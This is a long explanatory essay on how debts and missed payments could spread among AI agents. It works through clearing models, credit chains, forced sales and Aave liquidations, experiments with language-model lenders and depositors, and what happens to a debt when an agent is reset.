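Economists often analyse such cases with a model from Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*. Each agent pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has, and its creditors share the payment in proportion to their claims. If agent i owes Lᵢ in total and holds cash cᵢ, its payment pᵢ is

pᵢ = min(Lᵢ, cᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢpⱼ),

where aⱼᵢ is the share of agent j's debts that j owes to i. The sum is what i receives from other agents.

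Payments in the chain can be worked out one after another, but payments in a loop have to be solved for together. Suppose X holds 20 and owes Y 100, while Y has no cash and owes 60 to X and 60 to an outsider. Neither can pay in full, so Y splits everything it receives equally between X and the outsider. X's total payment is therefore its original 20 plus half of that total, which makes 40. Y sends 20 of that back to X and 20 to the outsider.

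Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists. Their algorithm finds it as follows:

1. Assume that every agent pays in full, and work out what each would then have.
2. Mark as a defaulter any agent that would have less than it owes.
3. Solve for the payments again, with defaulters paying all they have and the others paying in full.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new agent defaults.

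The early rounds use the most favourable assumptions, so an agent that defaults in them must also default in the final answer, as *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) explains. In the chain, only A defaults in the first round, because B and C would each have 120 if everyone paid. When A pays only 30, B defaults, and when B then pays only 50, C defaults too.

The shock is the 70 that the client fails to pay. A then leaves 70 unpaid, B 50 and C 30, so unpaid debts come to 150, but the agents lose only 70 in total. B and C lose 20 each and D loses 30, while A had nothing of its own to lose. The unpaid debts exceed the losses because some of the missing money is counted again at each debt it passes through. The 150 measures how much the agents failed to repay one another, and treating it as their total loss would give more than twice the true figure.

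Final losses equal the shock because default adds no losses in this model. The debts only determine who bears the loss. They would increase it if default caused further losses, such as legal fees or a job that an agent abandons halfway.

The rule for dividing a defaulting agent's money among its creditors also affects how many agents default. Suppose an agent has 50 and owes 50 each to a small supplier and a rich one. The small supplier has no cash and owes 50 to someone else. If the two suppliers share equally, the small one gets 25 and defaults. If the small one gets all 50, it can pay its own debt, but the rich supplier takes the whole loss and would have reason to object. *Control of Dynamic Financial Networks (The Extended Version)* (2022) notes that departing from proportional shares can greatly reduce the impact of a shock.

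### Stuck without being insolvent

Now suppose A owes B 100, B owes C 100 and C owes A 100, and none of them has any cash. Each agent's claims equal its debts, so none is insolvent, but they are in gridlock because none can pay first.

Netting, which means cancelling debts against one another, clears the ring without any money. Lending A 100 for a few seconds would also work, since A could pay B, B could pay C, C could pay A, and A could then repay the loan. If the agents accept part payments, a loan of just 10 is enough, because it can go round the ring ten times.

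The clearing equation has many solutions for this ring, because it holds whenever every agent pays the same amount, from 0 to 100. *Optimal Clearing Payments in a Financial Contagion Model* (2021) shows that several solutions can exist only if some group like this one is cut off from the rest of the network and from outside money. Economists usually choose the solution with the largest payments, because it leaves everyone best off. But agents that pay only from cash in hand would all pay nothing.

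Banks have dealt with this problem for decades. In an example from Danmarks Nationalbank (2001), bank A holds 15 and owes B 15, B holds 5 and owes C 20, and C holds 10 and owes A 25. If A pays first, B can then pay C, and C can pay A.

If A held only 10, none of the three could pay first. But a system that settled all the payments at once would leave A with 20, B with nothing and C with 5, so this is a gridlock that netting can solve. If B also started with no cash, it would end up 5 short even after netting. Danmarks Nationalbank calls that a deadlock, and someone has to bring in more money to resolve it. B may still be solvent, for example if it owns something it can't sell today.

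In *Gridlock Resolution in Interbank Payment Systems*, Bech and Soramäki (2001) simulated a gridlock-resolution algorithm using actual payments from the Danish and Finnish interbank systems and found that it reduced queues effectively.

Netting would not help the chain from A to D, because A owes 100 but has only 30, and no one in the chain owes A anything. Software that marks every overdue loan as a default, as the test-network lender CreditMesh does, would treat the chain and the ring alike. It would record three defaults in the ring, where the agents only needed to coordinate.

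### Credit chains

*Credit Chains* (Kiyotaki and Moore, 1997) models how debts between firms can deepen a recession. Firms in the model can't borrow from outside investors because they can't commit to repaying, but they can borrow from suppliers, who can withhold an input the firm needs. Competition forces suppliers to offer this credit even when they are short of cash, so each firm both lends and borrows.

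In one example, A has ordered 100 custom-made units from B, and B has ordered 100 from C, all at $1 each. A turns out to have only $60, so it can take only 60 units. B sells the other 40 as scrap for 50 cents each, which gives it $80 in total. B then takes 80 units from C, which sells the remaining 20 as scrap at the same price and ends up with $90. The shortfall shrinks from $40 to $20 to $10 because each scrap sale brings new cash into the chain.

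B might prefer to keep the 40 units until tomorrow, when A can pay $40 for them. Waiting is better for both A and B unless B can sell the units for scrap today and at least double the $20 by investing it. But if B waits, C receives only $60 and faces the same choice. If every supplier waits, the $40 shortfall passes down the chain without shrinking.

Kiyotaki and Moore also model a network in which each firm owes money partly to other firms and partly to suppliers with plenty of cash. When a shock reduces firms' net worth by 1 per cent, their final consumption also falls by 1 per cent if there are no credit chains. With chains, it falls by about 1.7 per cent if suppliers scrap undelivered goods and 2.8 per cent if they postpone delivery.

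The credit-chain explanation probably fits agents that buy on credit better than Minsky's investment cycle does, because a credit chain requires only unpaid invoices and agents with little cash. In the simulated coffee trade, the retailers never need to roll over debt, but the roasters that supply them still need the retailers' payments to pay the farms.

However, credit chains can form without a long period of calm, and the theory doesn't predict that lenders will become more generous. If defaults spread among agents through these chains, that would confirm that losses can pass from one agent to another through debts, but not that a period of calm had made those debts dangerous.

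Kiyotaki and Moore's model also fits AI agents imperfectly because its suppliers keep whatever the buyer can't pay for. An agent that sells computing time can offer an undelivered hour to someone else, perhaps at full price. But an agent that has delivered search results or data on credit has nothing to take back. If B had delivered all 100 units before A ran short, it would have A's $60 and no scrap to sell, so it would pass the whole $40 shortfall on to C.

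These effects appear large enough to matter among human firms. Altinoglu (2015) modelled supplier credit between American industries and estimated that the credit network accounts for 22 per cent of the fall in GDP after a financial shock to the whole economy.

Insurance could stop a chain of missed payments if an insurer with plenty of money covered unpaid invoices. Kiyotaki and Moore find that firms may sensibly decline it, because they have to pay the premium in advance with cash that would earn more in their own business. The same would apply to agents that are short of working capital, and these are also the agents most likely to miss a payment.

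### Many creditors or few

An agent can spread what it owes over many creditors or concentrate it on one. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found that the safer choice depends on the size of the shock, which in their model is a loss of income at one bank. Without the shock, each of the n banks earns a and must pay v to outside creditors before it pays other banks, so together they can spare n(a − v).

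In this example, ten agents each earn 100 and owe 95 to outside suppliers, such as computing companies. Each also owes 100 to other agents and is owed 100 by them. Each agent therefore has 5 to spare, for a total of 50. The table shows how many agents default when one loses 40 or 60 of its income.

| Who owes whom | Defaults after a loss of 40 | Defaults after a loss of 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each owes one other, in a ring | 7 | 10 |
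| Each owes all nine others equally | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, with equal debts inside each | 5 | 5 |

After losing 40, the agent uses its spare 5 and is 35 short. If it owes the nine other agents equally, each loses about 3.9, which its own spare 5 covers. In the ring, a single creditor loses the whole 35, absorbs 5 and passes on 30. Each later creditor also absorbs 5, so seven agents default, including the first, before the shortfall runs out.

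A loss of 60 is more than the ten agents can absorb. When each agent owes all the others, the nine creditors lose about 6.1 each at first, so they default too. They then pay one another less, which increases the losses. Splitting the agents into two groups protects five of them, but the first agent's outside suppliers then lose 35, compared with 10 in the fully linked network.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a banking system becomes more fragile when all the debts between banks grow by the same factor. If the agents in the ring owed each other only 5, the first agent's creditor could lose at most 5 and would still pay in full. Today's situation is much closer to this small-debt case, since agents of different operators owe each other almost nothing.

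Debts alone might not cause large cascades. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025), a review of the research, reports that models fitted to real interbank networks typically produce little contagion through defaults. Losses can be much larger when banks also hold the same assets and have to sell them. These findings may not apply to agents, because banks must hold capital against losses and nothing requires an agent to do so. For example, A had no capital when it missed the payment that started the chain.

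Caccioli also describes a model by Gai and Kapadia in which one failure can start a large cascade only if it reaches a connected group of banks, each of which could be ruined by a single borrower's default. Suppose an agent has 20 of its own capital and claims of 100, spread equally over its customers. One default costs it 25 if it has four customers, which ruins it, but only 16.7 if it has six, which it survives. More links therefore make each agent safer but give losses more ways to spread. As links increase, cascades become rare before they become impossible, but the rare ones bring down nearly the whole network.

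Research on AI agents has not yet reached the question of how one agent's missed payment causes others. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes the study of such risks as just beginning and works mainly with scenarios. There seem to be no published figures on how many customers an agent typically has or how much money it could afford to lose, though both would be useful.

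### Payments through chains of trust

Computer scientists have studied chains of debt as a way for strangers to trade without a common currency. *Liquidity in Credit Networks* (Dandekar, Goel and colleagues, 2010) analyses networks in which each member accepts IOUs from certain others, up to a limit. Suppose a seller trusts a broker for up to 10, and the broker trusts a buyer for up to 10. The buyer can purchase something for 6 from the seller by giving the broker an IOU for 6, while the broker gives the seller its own IOU for 6. If the seller later buys something worth 6 from the buyer, each IOU returns to its issuer and both debts are cancelled.

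The network's limit on losses is one of its attractions. An attacker that adds a thousand fake members can take no more than the credit that honest members extended to them. Dandekar and colleagues add that only those who trusted the attacker lose anything.

That is true only if those members can afford the loss. If the buyer disappears, the broker loses 6. But if the broker has only 2, it pays the seller 2 and the seller loses the other 4. The total loss is still 6, as the clearing model implies, but part of it falls on a seller that never trusted the buyer. *Strategic Formation of Credit Networks* (Dandekar, Goel and colleagues, 2015) states that risk in its model comes only from direct links, so the model can't show whether losses would spread further.

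Dense networks also carry payments more reliably. In the 2010 paper, randomly chosen members repeatedly try to pay one another, and a payment fails if no chain of unused credit connects them. When the members form a long line, doubling its length cuts the proportion of payments that succeed to about a quarter. When every member has a link to every other, doubling the membership roughly halves the proportion that fail. Agents that wanted reliable payments would therefore favour the dense links that Acemoglu and colleagues found dangerous in a large shock.

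Agents that choose whom to trust may form a star, with credit concentrated on one member. The 2015 paper finds that this tends to happen when everyone knows each member's risk of default, and that the stars disappear when members know less about distant strangers. If defaults are common or trade brings little gain, there may be no credit at all. In a star, one company or agent would be the main debtor of all the others. According to Caccioli, networks with a few very large hubs withstand the failure of a random member better but suffer more if a hub fails.

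Locked deposits can replace trust in these networks, as they do in x402's batch settlement, but they tie up money. *Liquidity in Credit Networks with Constrained Agents* (Ramseyer, 2019) describes the same trade-off between safety and available money in cryptocurrency payment networks.

### What faster settlement changes

Faster settlement leaves less debt outstanding. A seller that delivers data worth 10 an hour has 240 at risk if it collects once a day, but only 10 if it collects every hour. Agents can settle every few seconds at little cost, so they may never need to carry the month of unpaid invoices that human firms accept.

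But agents then need cash earlier. Suppose A buys 100 of services from B in the morning and B buys 100 from A in the afternoon. If they settle in the evening, the debts cancel and neither needs any cash, but if they pay immediately, A needs 100 in the morning. Banking Exchange reports the same trade-off from a Singapore Management University study of retail payments: settling net balances at the end of the day needs less money but leaves unpaid amounts at risk until then. The IMF (1997) warned that payments in a real-time system may be delayed or rejected when the payer lacks funds or collateral.

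Speed also leaves less time to arrange relief. In the chain from A to D, B is 50 short after A's default. If B's debt fell due a month later, B could look for a loan or ask C for more time. If the debt fell due five minutes later, B might default before its operator noticed the shortfall.

Automatic default terms can increase the loss. Suppose the contracts take a fee of 5 from each agent that defaults and pay it to an outside collector. A pays B 25, B pays C 40 and C pays D 55. The agents now lose a total of 85 instead of 70.

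The fees do more obvious harm if the client was merely late. Suppose it pays the missing 70 two hours after the deadline. With a day's grace, every agent would pay in full and lose nothing. Under the automatic terms, A, B and C have each paid 5 in fees by then, a total of 15. A can pay B only 95, and B ends up with 10 and C with 15 instead of 20 each.

A grace period can do harm, as Kiyotaki and Moore's example of postponed orders shows. If the client never pays, waiting brings in no cash, and each creditor that waits leaves its own creditors short.

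The clearing model can't represent these delays, because every debt in it falls due at once. Kusnetsov's thesis extends the model to several due dates and shows that single-date models can underestimate systemic risk. Suppose an agent has 100, owes one creditor 100 today and another 100 next month, and will earn nothing in between. In a single-date model, each creditor would get 50. In practice, the agent may pay today's creditor in full and have nothing left for next month's. If next month's creditor could survive a loss of 50 but not 100, it would then default, which the single-date model would not predict.

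Losses can spread before anyone misses a payment. Caccioli describes DebtRank, in which lenders write down a loan in proportion as soon as the borrower loses some of its capital. Suppose B has 20 of capital and A owes it 100. If A loses a tenth of its capital, B writes off 10, half of its own. If C also has 20 of capital and B owes it 100, C writes off 50 and becomes insolvent on paper, although A may still pay every debt in full. Agents that revalued their loans every minute could spread these write-downs quickly, whereas lenders that waited for a missed payment would record no loss.

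Software could also speed up debt relief. Kiyotaki and Moore point out that firms in a ring would all gain by forgiving one another's debts, but each gains even more if it insists on payment while the others forgive. A blockchain transaction can cancel all the debts in a ring or none of them, which removes that temptation. The agents would have to record their debts on compatible ledgers and agree to such cancellations in advance, since there may be no time to negotiate once payments stop.

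A ledger could shorten the original chain too, by replacing its three debts with a single debt of 100 from A to D. B and C would keep their 20 each, and only A would default. But D would lose 70 instead of 30, on a debt owed by an agent it had never agreed to trust.

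## How refused renewals and forced sales turn a shortfall into a collapse

An agent can fail even when all its customers pay on time. The reseller that bought a year of computing time with a one-month loan owes 1,212 when the loan falls due and has 120 in cash. It can clear the debt if its lender keeps renewing the loan, but if the lender refuses, it has to sell its remaining eleven months of capacity. Those months would earn 1,320 if sold one at a time, but suppose a buyer who takes them all today pays only 70 per cent of that, or 924. Together with its cash, the agent then has 1,044, which leaves 168 of the debt unpaid.

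A single lender would have little reason to refuse renewal, because it would lose the 168 itself. With several lenders, the first to ask gets all its money back, and the quick sale leaves less for the rest.

### When refusing makes sense

The settings in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, by Fu, Xu and Ren, show how little it can take to ruin a sound borrower. The borrower owes 1 to each of eight lenders, and the debts grow by 2 per cent a round for seven rounds. It has 0.2 in cash and assets that will pay 9.5 in total, but nothing before round 4. If every lender waits until the end, the borrower will have about 9.7, enough to repay the 9.19 it owes.

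Two of the loans fall due in round 1. If both lenders ask for their money, the borrower must find 2.04. It spends its cash and raises the other 1.84 by selling assets early at 70 per cent of their value, which means giving up 2.63 of later income. It can then expect 6.87 from its remaining assets but will owe the other six lenders 6.89, so it is insolvent. The same happens if any two lenders withdraw their money before round 4.

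The two lenders that left received 1.02 each. Selling everything else at the same discount gives the other six about 0.80 each, compared with 1.149 if the borrower had survived to round 7. A lender whose loan falls due in round 1 should therefore wait only if it thinks the borrower has at least a 63 per cent chance of survival. The true threshold is a little lower, because a lender that waits can still ask for its money a round later. A lender that puts the chance at 50 per cent should ask for its money immediately, even if it knows that the borrower could pay everyone given enough time.

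Economists often analyse such cases with Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 model of bank runs, in which depositors do best by doing what they expect the others to do. Either everyone stays or everyone leaves, and Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, point out that the model cannot predict which will happen. Later models can, by giving each depositor a slightly different private signal about the bank's health, but their predictions depend on assumptions about those signals that are hard to check.

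### Language models as lenders

Fu and colleagues gave seven language models this rollover problem and two others: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiniMax M3.

In the bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank pays them first from cash, then by selling long-term assets at 85 per cent of face value. It is much sturdier than the borrower and fails only if depositors withdraw more than 8.48 of their 15 units. In the crowdfunding problem, 15 backers can each pledge one unit to a project that needs 14. A backer that waits earns interest on its money, and backers get their pledges back if the project never launches.

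The agents could not communicate or make promises, and saw only their own position and the previous round's totals. Across 35 episodes in each setting, 77 per cent of the bank-run episodes and 83 per cent of the rollover episodes ended in failure, and 23 per cent of the crowdfunding projects never launched. In the rollover setting, 26 of the 29 borrowers that failed did so before their first assets paid out.

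No model kept all of its banks and borrowers from failing. With DeepSeek, all five banks survived, but all five borrowers failed. With Claude Sonnet 5, all five banks failed, but three of the five borrowers survived. With either GPT model, every bank and every borrower failed.

The way agents answered probably raised the failure rate. Each lender reported a probability of asking for its money, and the software then drew an action at random using that probability. If every lender reported 20 per cent at each decision, the borrower would face at least two requests before round 4, and so fail, about 43 per cent of the time. If the software instead took each lender's more likely action, every lender would wait. Fu and colleagues list a version in which agents choose directly as a further check.

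This can't explain all of the failures, because the agents' average reported chance of withdrawing in the bank runs also rose towards 53 per cent as the rounds went on. A reminder in the depositors' instructions that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk" may have encouraged this.

### Promises to stay

Fu and colleagues then tested three ways for agents to promise to leave their money in. The software enforced each promise while it lasted.

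- Paid offers: the bank, borrower or project founder offers individual agents extra money to commit. They cannot back out, and receive the extra only if the venture succeeds.
- Unpaid agreements: the bank, borrower or founder asks agents to commit for nothing. They can leave after giving a round's notice.
- Coalitions: the lenders, depositors or backers organise themselves. Members can see how much the others have committed, must give notice before leaving, and can't rejoin.

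The table shows how many of the 35 episodes failed.

| Setting | No promises | Paid offers | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank run | 27 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Debt rollover | 29 | 17 | 13 | 15 |
| Crowdfunding | 8 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Coalitions worked best for bank runs and unpaid agreements worked best for rollovers, but the two differed by only one bank in the first case and two borrowers in the second, which is too little to support a firm ranking. Paid offers launched the most crowdfunding projects, but coalitions launched them sooner (in round 1.3 on average, versus 3.3) and left the participants better off overall.

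Paying for promises is expensive for a borrower that is already short. In the rollover problem, its assets exceed what it will owe by about 0.51. An offer of 0.05 to each of the eight lenders would use up 0.40 of that, and the software counts the promised payments as debts when it checks the borrower's solvency.

Agents pay nothing when they promise money, but their promises may reassure others that have not promised any. One depositor running on Claude Sonnet 5 put its chance of withdrawing at 5 per cent, citing the 5.6 units that others had committed and the lack of withdrawals. The bank-run and rollover episodes succeeded 82 per cent of the time when agents had committed more than 45 per cent of the money within three rounds, and 37 per cent of the time when they had committed no more than 10 per cent.

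That comparison overstates the effect of early promises, because the low group includes every episode in which promises were impossible. Agents that are inclined to stay are also more likely to promise to stay. Some of the improvement is mechanical, since agents cannot withdraw money they have locked, but they had to choose to lock it, and not all did. With coalitions available, the two GPT models still lost nine banks out of ten and all ten borrowers.

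With only five episodes per model in each condition, a model that failed all five could plausibly have a true success rate as high as 43 per cent. One model also played every role in an episode, so the lenders may have been more alike than lenders run by different operators would be.

Fu and colleagues chose settings in which the venture would succeed if agents cooperated but could fail if they did not, so the 83 per cent is not an estimate of how often real borrowers would fail. But the results do not depend entirely on a borrower that two lenders can ruin. In a variant with four of the models, the borrower started with 0.5 in cash, enough to survive losing the first two lenders in round 1. Without promises, outcomes were no better than in the original setup.

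The experiment tests only the collapse. Each episode begins with a borrower that already owes eight lenders and holds almost no cash, and no agent chose to put it in that position. The results therefore support the premise that a shortfall can spread among AI agents, but they are not evidence that a calm period would lead agents to lend so much.

### Depositors that read one another's posts

The lenders in that experiment could react only to totals, whereas the depositors in Rajan and Ruaño's simulation can send messages to one another. The simulation has three banks, modelled on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank, with 50 depositors each. GPT-4.1 mini decides whether each depositor withdraws or stays, and can write a short post that the depositor's contacts read in the next round. A few depositors have many contacts and most have few, a pattern based on Twitter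 data from March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Some depositors have accounts at two banks.

In the main run, Silicon Valley Bank failed after depositors withdrew 30 per cent of their money, and First Republic failed after withdrawals of 40 per cent. The regional bank lost 6 per cent of its deposits and survived. This matches the order of events in 2023, but the result comes from a single run, and Rajan and Ruaño scripted part of the first two banks' decline.

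Another 4,900 runs varied the links between depositors. Using language models for all of them would have taken tens of millions of calls, so a simple formula probably made most of the decisions. First Republic never failed when there were no links. It failed in 1 run out of 20 when depositors could only talk to others at their own bank, and in 4 out of 20 when the banks only shared depositors. With both kinds of link, it failed in 13 out of 20. When news of trouble at Silicon Valley Bank also made First Republic look riskier, it failed in 17.

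Shared depositors and conversation did much more damage together than separately, because a shared depositor can carry alarm to a second bank, where depositors can spread it by talking to each other. AI agents that lend to the same borrowers and read the same message board would be linked in both ways.

Rajan and Ruaño also describe a sharp tipping point when the strength of the news effect, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches about 0.10, but the change looks more gradual in their figures. Depending on the other links, First Republic failed in 0 to 65 per cent of runs at a strength of zero, 35 to 55 per cent at 0.15, and 80 to 100 per cent in most cases at 0.30.

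The prompt also weakens the simulation as evidence about how language models behave, because it described each depositor as more likely to withdraw if its neighbours were worried or many people had withdrawn in the last round. The simulation is better evidence of how far alarm spreads once agents react to one another than of whether they would react without such instructions.

### How one forced sale causes the next

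Borrowers that own the same asset can cause one another to fail even if they owe one another nothing and no lender has become less willing to lend. Suppose an agent holds 10 tokens worth 100 each and owes 700, a loan-to-value ratio of 70 per cent. Its lender sells the collateral once the ratio reaches 80 per cent. That happens when the price falls 12.5 per cent, leaving the 10 tokens worth 700 / 0.8 = 875 in total.

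Suppose there are 300 such agents with 10 tokens each. A hundred of them owe 700, a hundred owe 660 and a hundred owe 600. Every 100 tokens sold lowers the price by 0.6. For simplicity, all sales in a round take place at the price from the start of that round, and the price falls afterward. Bad news then cuts the price from 100 to 87.

1. The agents that owe 700 are now at 80.5 per cent. Their lenders sell about 8 tokens from each to recover the loans, or 805 in all, and the price falls to 82.2.
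2. The agents that owe 660 would have been safe at 87, but at 82.2 they reach 80.3 per cent. Their lenders sell another 803 tokens, and the price falls to 77.4.

The agents that owe 600 are at 77.6 per cent, so the sales stop. The price has fallen by 22.6, with 13 due to the news and 9.6 due to the forced sales.

A slightly deeper market would have prevented the second round. If selling 100 tokens had lowered the price by only 0.5, the first sales would have left it just under 83, and the agents that owe 660 would have been safe. Smaller debts would have prevented both rounds. Had every agent owed 500, the price would have had to fall to 62.5 before any of them sold. The build-up matters because lenders that allow larger loans during a calm period bring more borrowers close to the threshold.

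Lenders could also sell less. To bring the first hundred agents back to 75 per cent, they need to sell only about 2.2 tokens from each, which takes the price to 85.7 and triggers no further sales. Aave is adopting partial sales of this kind in the fourth version of its software. But the borrower still owes 510, so the lender loses more if the price keeps falling.

### Liquidations in automated lending

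Aave is probably the closest real example of lenders that follow fixed rules. Outsiders earn a small reward for liquidating its loans, and any amount still unpaid when the collateral runs out is bad debt. The borrowers are mostly people and companies, so Aave's record shows how the rules perform rather than how AI agents behave.

The rules worked well in early 2026. In a risk report posted on Aave's governance forum, Chaos Labs (2026) counted liquidations over seven days around 31 January and 2 February. Liquidators repaid $193.12 million of debt and took collateral worth $202.47 million, keeping about $9.3 million as their reward. The bad debt was about $30,000, or $1 for every $6,400 repaid. Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi Protocols* reports $429 million of liquidations across 12,500 transactions for a period ending 5 February, during a sell-off in which bitcoin and ether fell by 30 to 40 per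 cent.

The latest test came on 4 December 2026, amid fears that AI laboratories' advances had weakened the cryptography behind cryptocurrencies. *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that bitcoin fell by about 10 per cent in 30 minutes that evening. Within two hours, three large Aave positions involving 31,636 ether, worth about $44.7 million, had been liquidated (EconoTimes, *Three Positions on Aave Liquidated, Involving 31,636 Ether (ETH)*, 2026). Three others held 209,651 ether, more than six times as much. Ether was trading at $1,417, and a further fall of about 2 per cent would have put all three past their liquidation thresholds. It is too early to know how much bad debt the episode left.

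Forced sales were much larger on exchanges, where traders borrow to bet on prices. EconoTimes' *Crypto Exchanges Liquidate $3.74 Billion in Fifth-Largest Event on Record* (2026) reports that these sales totaled $3.74 billion in 24 hours.

*DeFi Lending* (Chiu and Danisman, 2026), a Bank of Canada study of Aave, found that liquidations come in concentrated waves but have little effect on wider markets. In the example above, the market for ether is deep enough to absorb most forced sales. If agents borrowed against a small token or reserved computing time, their collateral would have far fewer buyers. In Li's simulated lending market, a few borrowers' purchases were enough to move the price.

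Chiu and Danisman found that many Aave users also take on more debt than a single loan would allow. They borrow against their tokens, buy more tokens, and borrow against those too. If they can borrow up to 70 per cent of their tokens' value, someone who starts with 100 can end up with tokens worth 333 and a debt of 233. A price fall of 12.5 per cent then wipes out 42 of the original 100 and raises the debt to 80 per cent of the tokens' value, the threshold for liquidation.

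Some real safety margins are much thinner than 12.5 per cent. In September 2026, Aave was considering a proposal to let people borrow up to 81 per cent of the value of two bitcoin-backed tokens. A fully borrowed position could then survive a price fall of only 4.7 per cent, down from 6.4 per cent (Wright, 2026, *Narrowing price cushions leave Bitcoin loans vulnerable to 4.7% price dips*). In December, bitcoin fell by more than 6.4 per cent in half an hour. The proposal resembles the shrinking safety margins that Minsky described, although a calm market may not have prompted it.

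The system also relies on a few liquidators. *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026) covers 18,750 Aave liquidations and finds that the five busiest liquidators made 46 per cent of them. If AI agents took over this work and ran on the same model, one fault in that model could stop a large share of liquidations just when lenders needed them.

### A run on an automated lender

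Liquidation protects lenders only if the collateral is worth something. In April 2026, an attacker exploited a small crypto project called KelpDAO and created 116,500 tokens without the ether that was supposed to back them. Aave accepted the tokens as collateral. The resulting bad debt was an estimated $177 million to $196 million (Miller 2026, *Aave's Value Plummets Following Exploit*), thousands of times the loss in the February sell-off.

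Bloomberg's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run* (2026) describes the $10 billion run by Aave's depositors that then followed, and the improvised negotiations in which Aave's founder and allied projects put up money so that users could withdraw. People had to negotiate this rescue because the software, which kept applying its rules to loans throughout, had no rule for persuading depositors to stay.

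The episode combines both mechanisms. Aave's loans have no due date, so nobody can refuse to renew them, but its depositors can withdraw their money at any time, like the lenders in the rollover experiment. An automated lending pool for AI agents would have the same weakness if other agents supplied its money and could withdraw it on demand.

### Lenders that can bargain

A lender with discretion can accept an alternative to an immediate sale. During the December crash, Trump Media reportedly received a margin call, a lender's demand for more security, on a $200 million loan. It paid $25 million in cash, according to Daodu (2026) in *How Low Could Bitcoin Go Before Trump Media Faces Another Margin Call?*. The story rests on a single anonymous source, according to Tiarsmith (2026) in *Trump Media Reportedly Hit With Margin Call On $200 Million Loan*, but this kind of arrangement is ordinary.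 If the lender had sold the bitcoin instead, the sale would have pushed the price down further.

AI agents could strike such deals in seconds, which might stop a run of forced sales early. But discretion also lets a lender act sooner than a rule would. Under the terms above, a borrower at 60 per cent is safe until the price falls by 25 per cent, however worried its lenders are. A lender with discretion might demand its money at 60 per cent because it expects the others to do the same. The models that Fu and colleagues tested faced no fixed trigger, and most of their borrowers still failed.

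Agents that lend without collateral would have nothing to seize, so Aave's low losses in February are weak evidence of how they would fare. Their main protection would be an agreement, made before trouble starts, to wait before demanding repayment. In the rollover experiment, a pause of three rounds would be enough. If two lenders asked for their money in round 4 instead of round 1, the borrower would owe them 2.16. It could pay that from its cash and the 2 that its first assets had just brought in, without selling anything early.

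A pause like this helps only a borrower whose assets are worth more than its debts. If the assets would eventually pay 6 instead of 9.5, the lenders would lose money however long they waited, and the pause would give the borrower three more rounds to waste what was left. A lending agent therefore needs to know whether the borrower's assets will eventually cover its debts, and the borrower has an incentive to say they will even if they won't.

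## What happens to a debt when the agent that owes it is reset

A lender that agrees to wait for its money assumes that the borrower will still be there when its assets pay out. This is uncertain when the borrower is an AI agent, because its operator can wipe its memory or restart it from an earlier saved copy, and the restarted agent may have no record of the loan.

Suppose a research agent with no money borrows 100 from another agent on Tuesday and must repay 105 on Friday. It spends 70 on data for a report that a customer will buy for 110 on Thursday. On Wednesday, when the agent has 30 left, its operator resets it.

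### What each kind of reset changes

The operator controls the agent's memory but not the lender's books. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, says more generally that a payment or a record in someone else's system is outside the agent's own state and often can't literally be undone. The table applies this to debts and includes shutdown, copying and a rollback of the ledger.

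| Event | Creditor's claim | Debtor's cash | Debtor's repayment record | Debtor's knowledge of the debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory wipe | stays | stays | stays | gone until it reads the ledger |
| Return to an earlier snapshot | stays | stays at today's level | stays | gone if the snapshot predates the loan |
| Shutdown | stays, but the debtor stops earning | stays in the account | stays | kept or deleted, as the operator chooses |
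| Copying | one claim, which one or both copies may owe | one balance, which both copies may be able to spend | one record, unless the copy gets its own identity | both copies have it |
| Rollback of the ledger | gone if the loan came after the rollback point | returns to its earlier level | returns to its earlier state | stays |

A memory wipe leaves a debt that the debtor doesn't know about. If the ledger is rolled back instead, the agent may remember a loan that no longer appears on it.

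A reset can also cause a default. If the half-finished report existed only in the research agent's memory, the reset erases it and the customer won't pay the 110. The agent, which was about to repay its loan in full, now has 30 and owes 105.

### The argument that resets make debt crises harmless

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An operator can return a failed agent to working order within minutes.
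2. The restarted agent doesn't owe what it owed before.
3. Once the debtor no longer owes the money, the debt does no more harm.
4. So a debt crisis among agents would do no lasting damage.

The first premise is mostly right, with lost work as the exception. The second is false for a memory wipe or a return to a snapshot, because the claim is still recorded on the ledger. The third would fail even if the lenders had agreed that a reset would cancel the debt, because the debt is also the creditor's asset.

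Suppose the lender had 20 of its own money and borrowed the other 80 from a third agent, the data is now worthless, and there is no interest. If the claim stands, the research agent hands over its 30, and the lender passes it to the third agent. The lender loses 20 and the third agent loses 50. If the reset cancels the claim, the research agent keeps the 30, the lender still loses 20, and the third agent loses 80.

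Cancelling the debt therefore increases the creditors' losses. Resetting the lender and the third agent too wouldn't help, because the 70 has gone to the data supplier, which has no reason to return it.

The argument does work when one operator owns both agents and the ledger. The operator's gain and loss cancel, as with the planning agent that owed 30 to a research agent, so the operator can delete the debt and restart both agents without making anyone poorer. It can't recover the computing time the agents used, but it had already paid for that.

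"One operator" must mean one legal person here. Suppose a group of companies puts each agent in a separate subsidiary, and the research agent's subsidiary owes an outside supplier 30. If the group cancels the planning agent's debt, the research agent's subsidiary may be unable to pay the supplier. The supplier could then lose up to 30, although the group's accounts would look the same as before.

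### Rolling back a public ledger

When agents belong to different operators, a reset removes the claim only if it changes the ledger they share. Such changes are rare on public blockchains. The best-known case followed the 2016 theft of ether from The DAO, an investment fund run by code on Ethereum.

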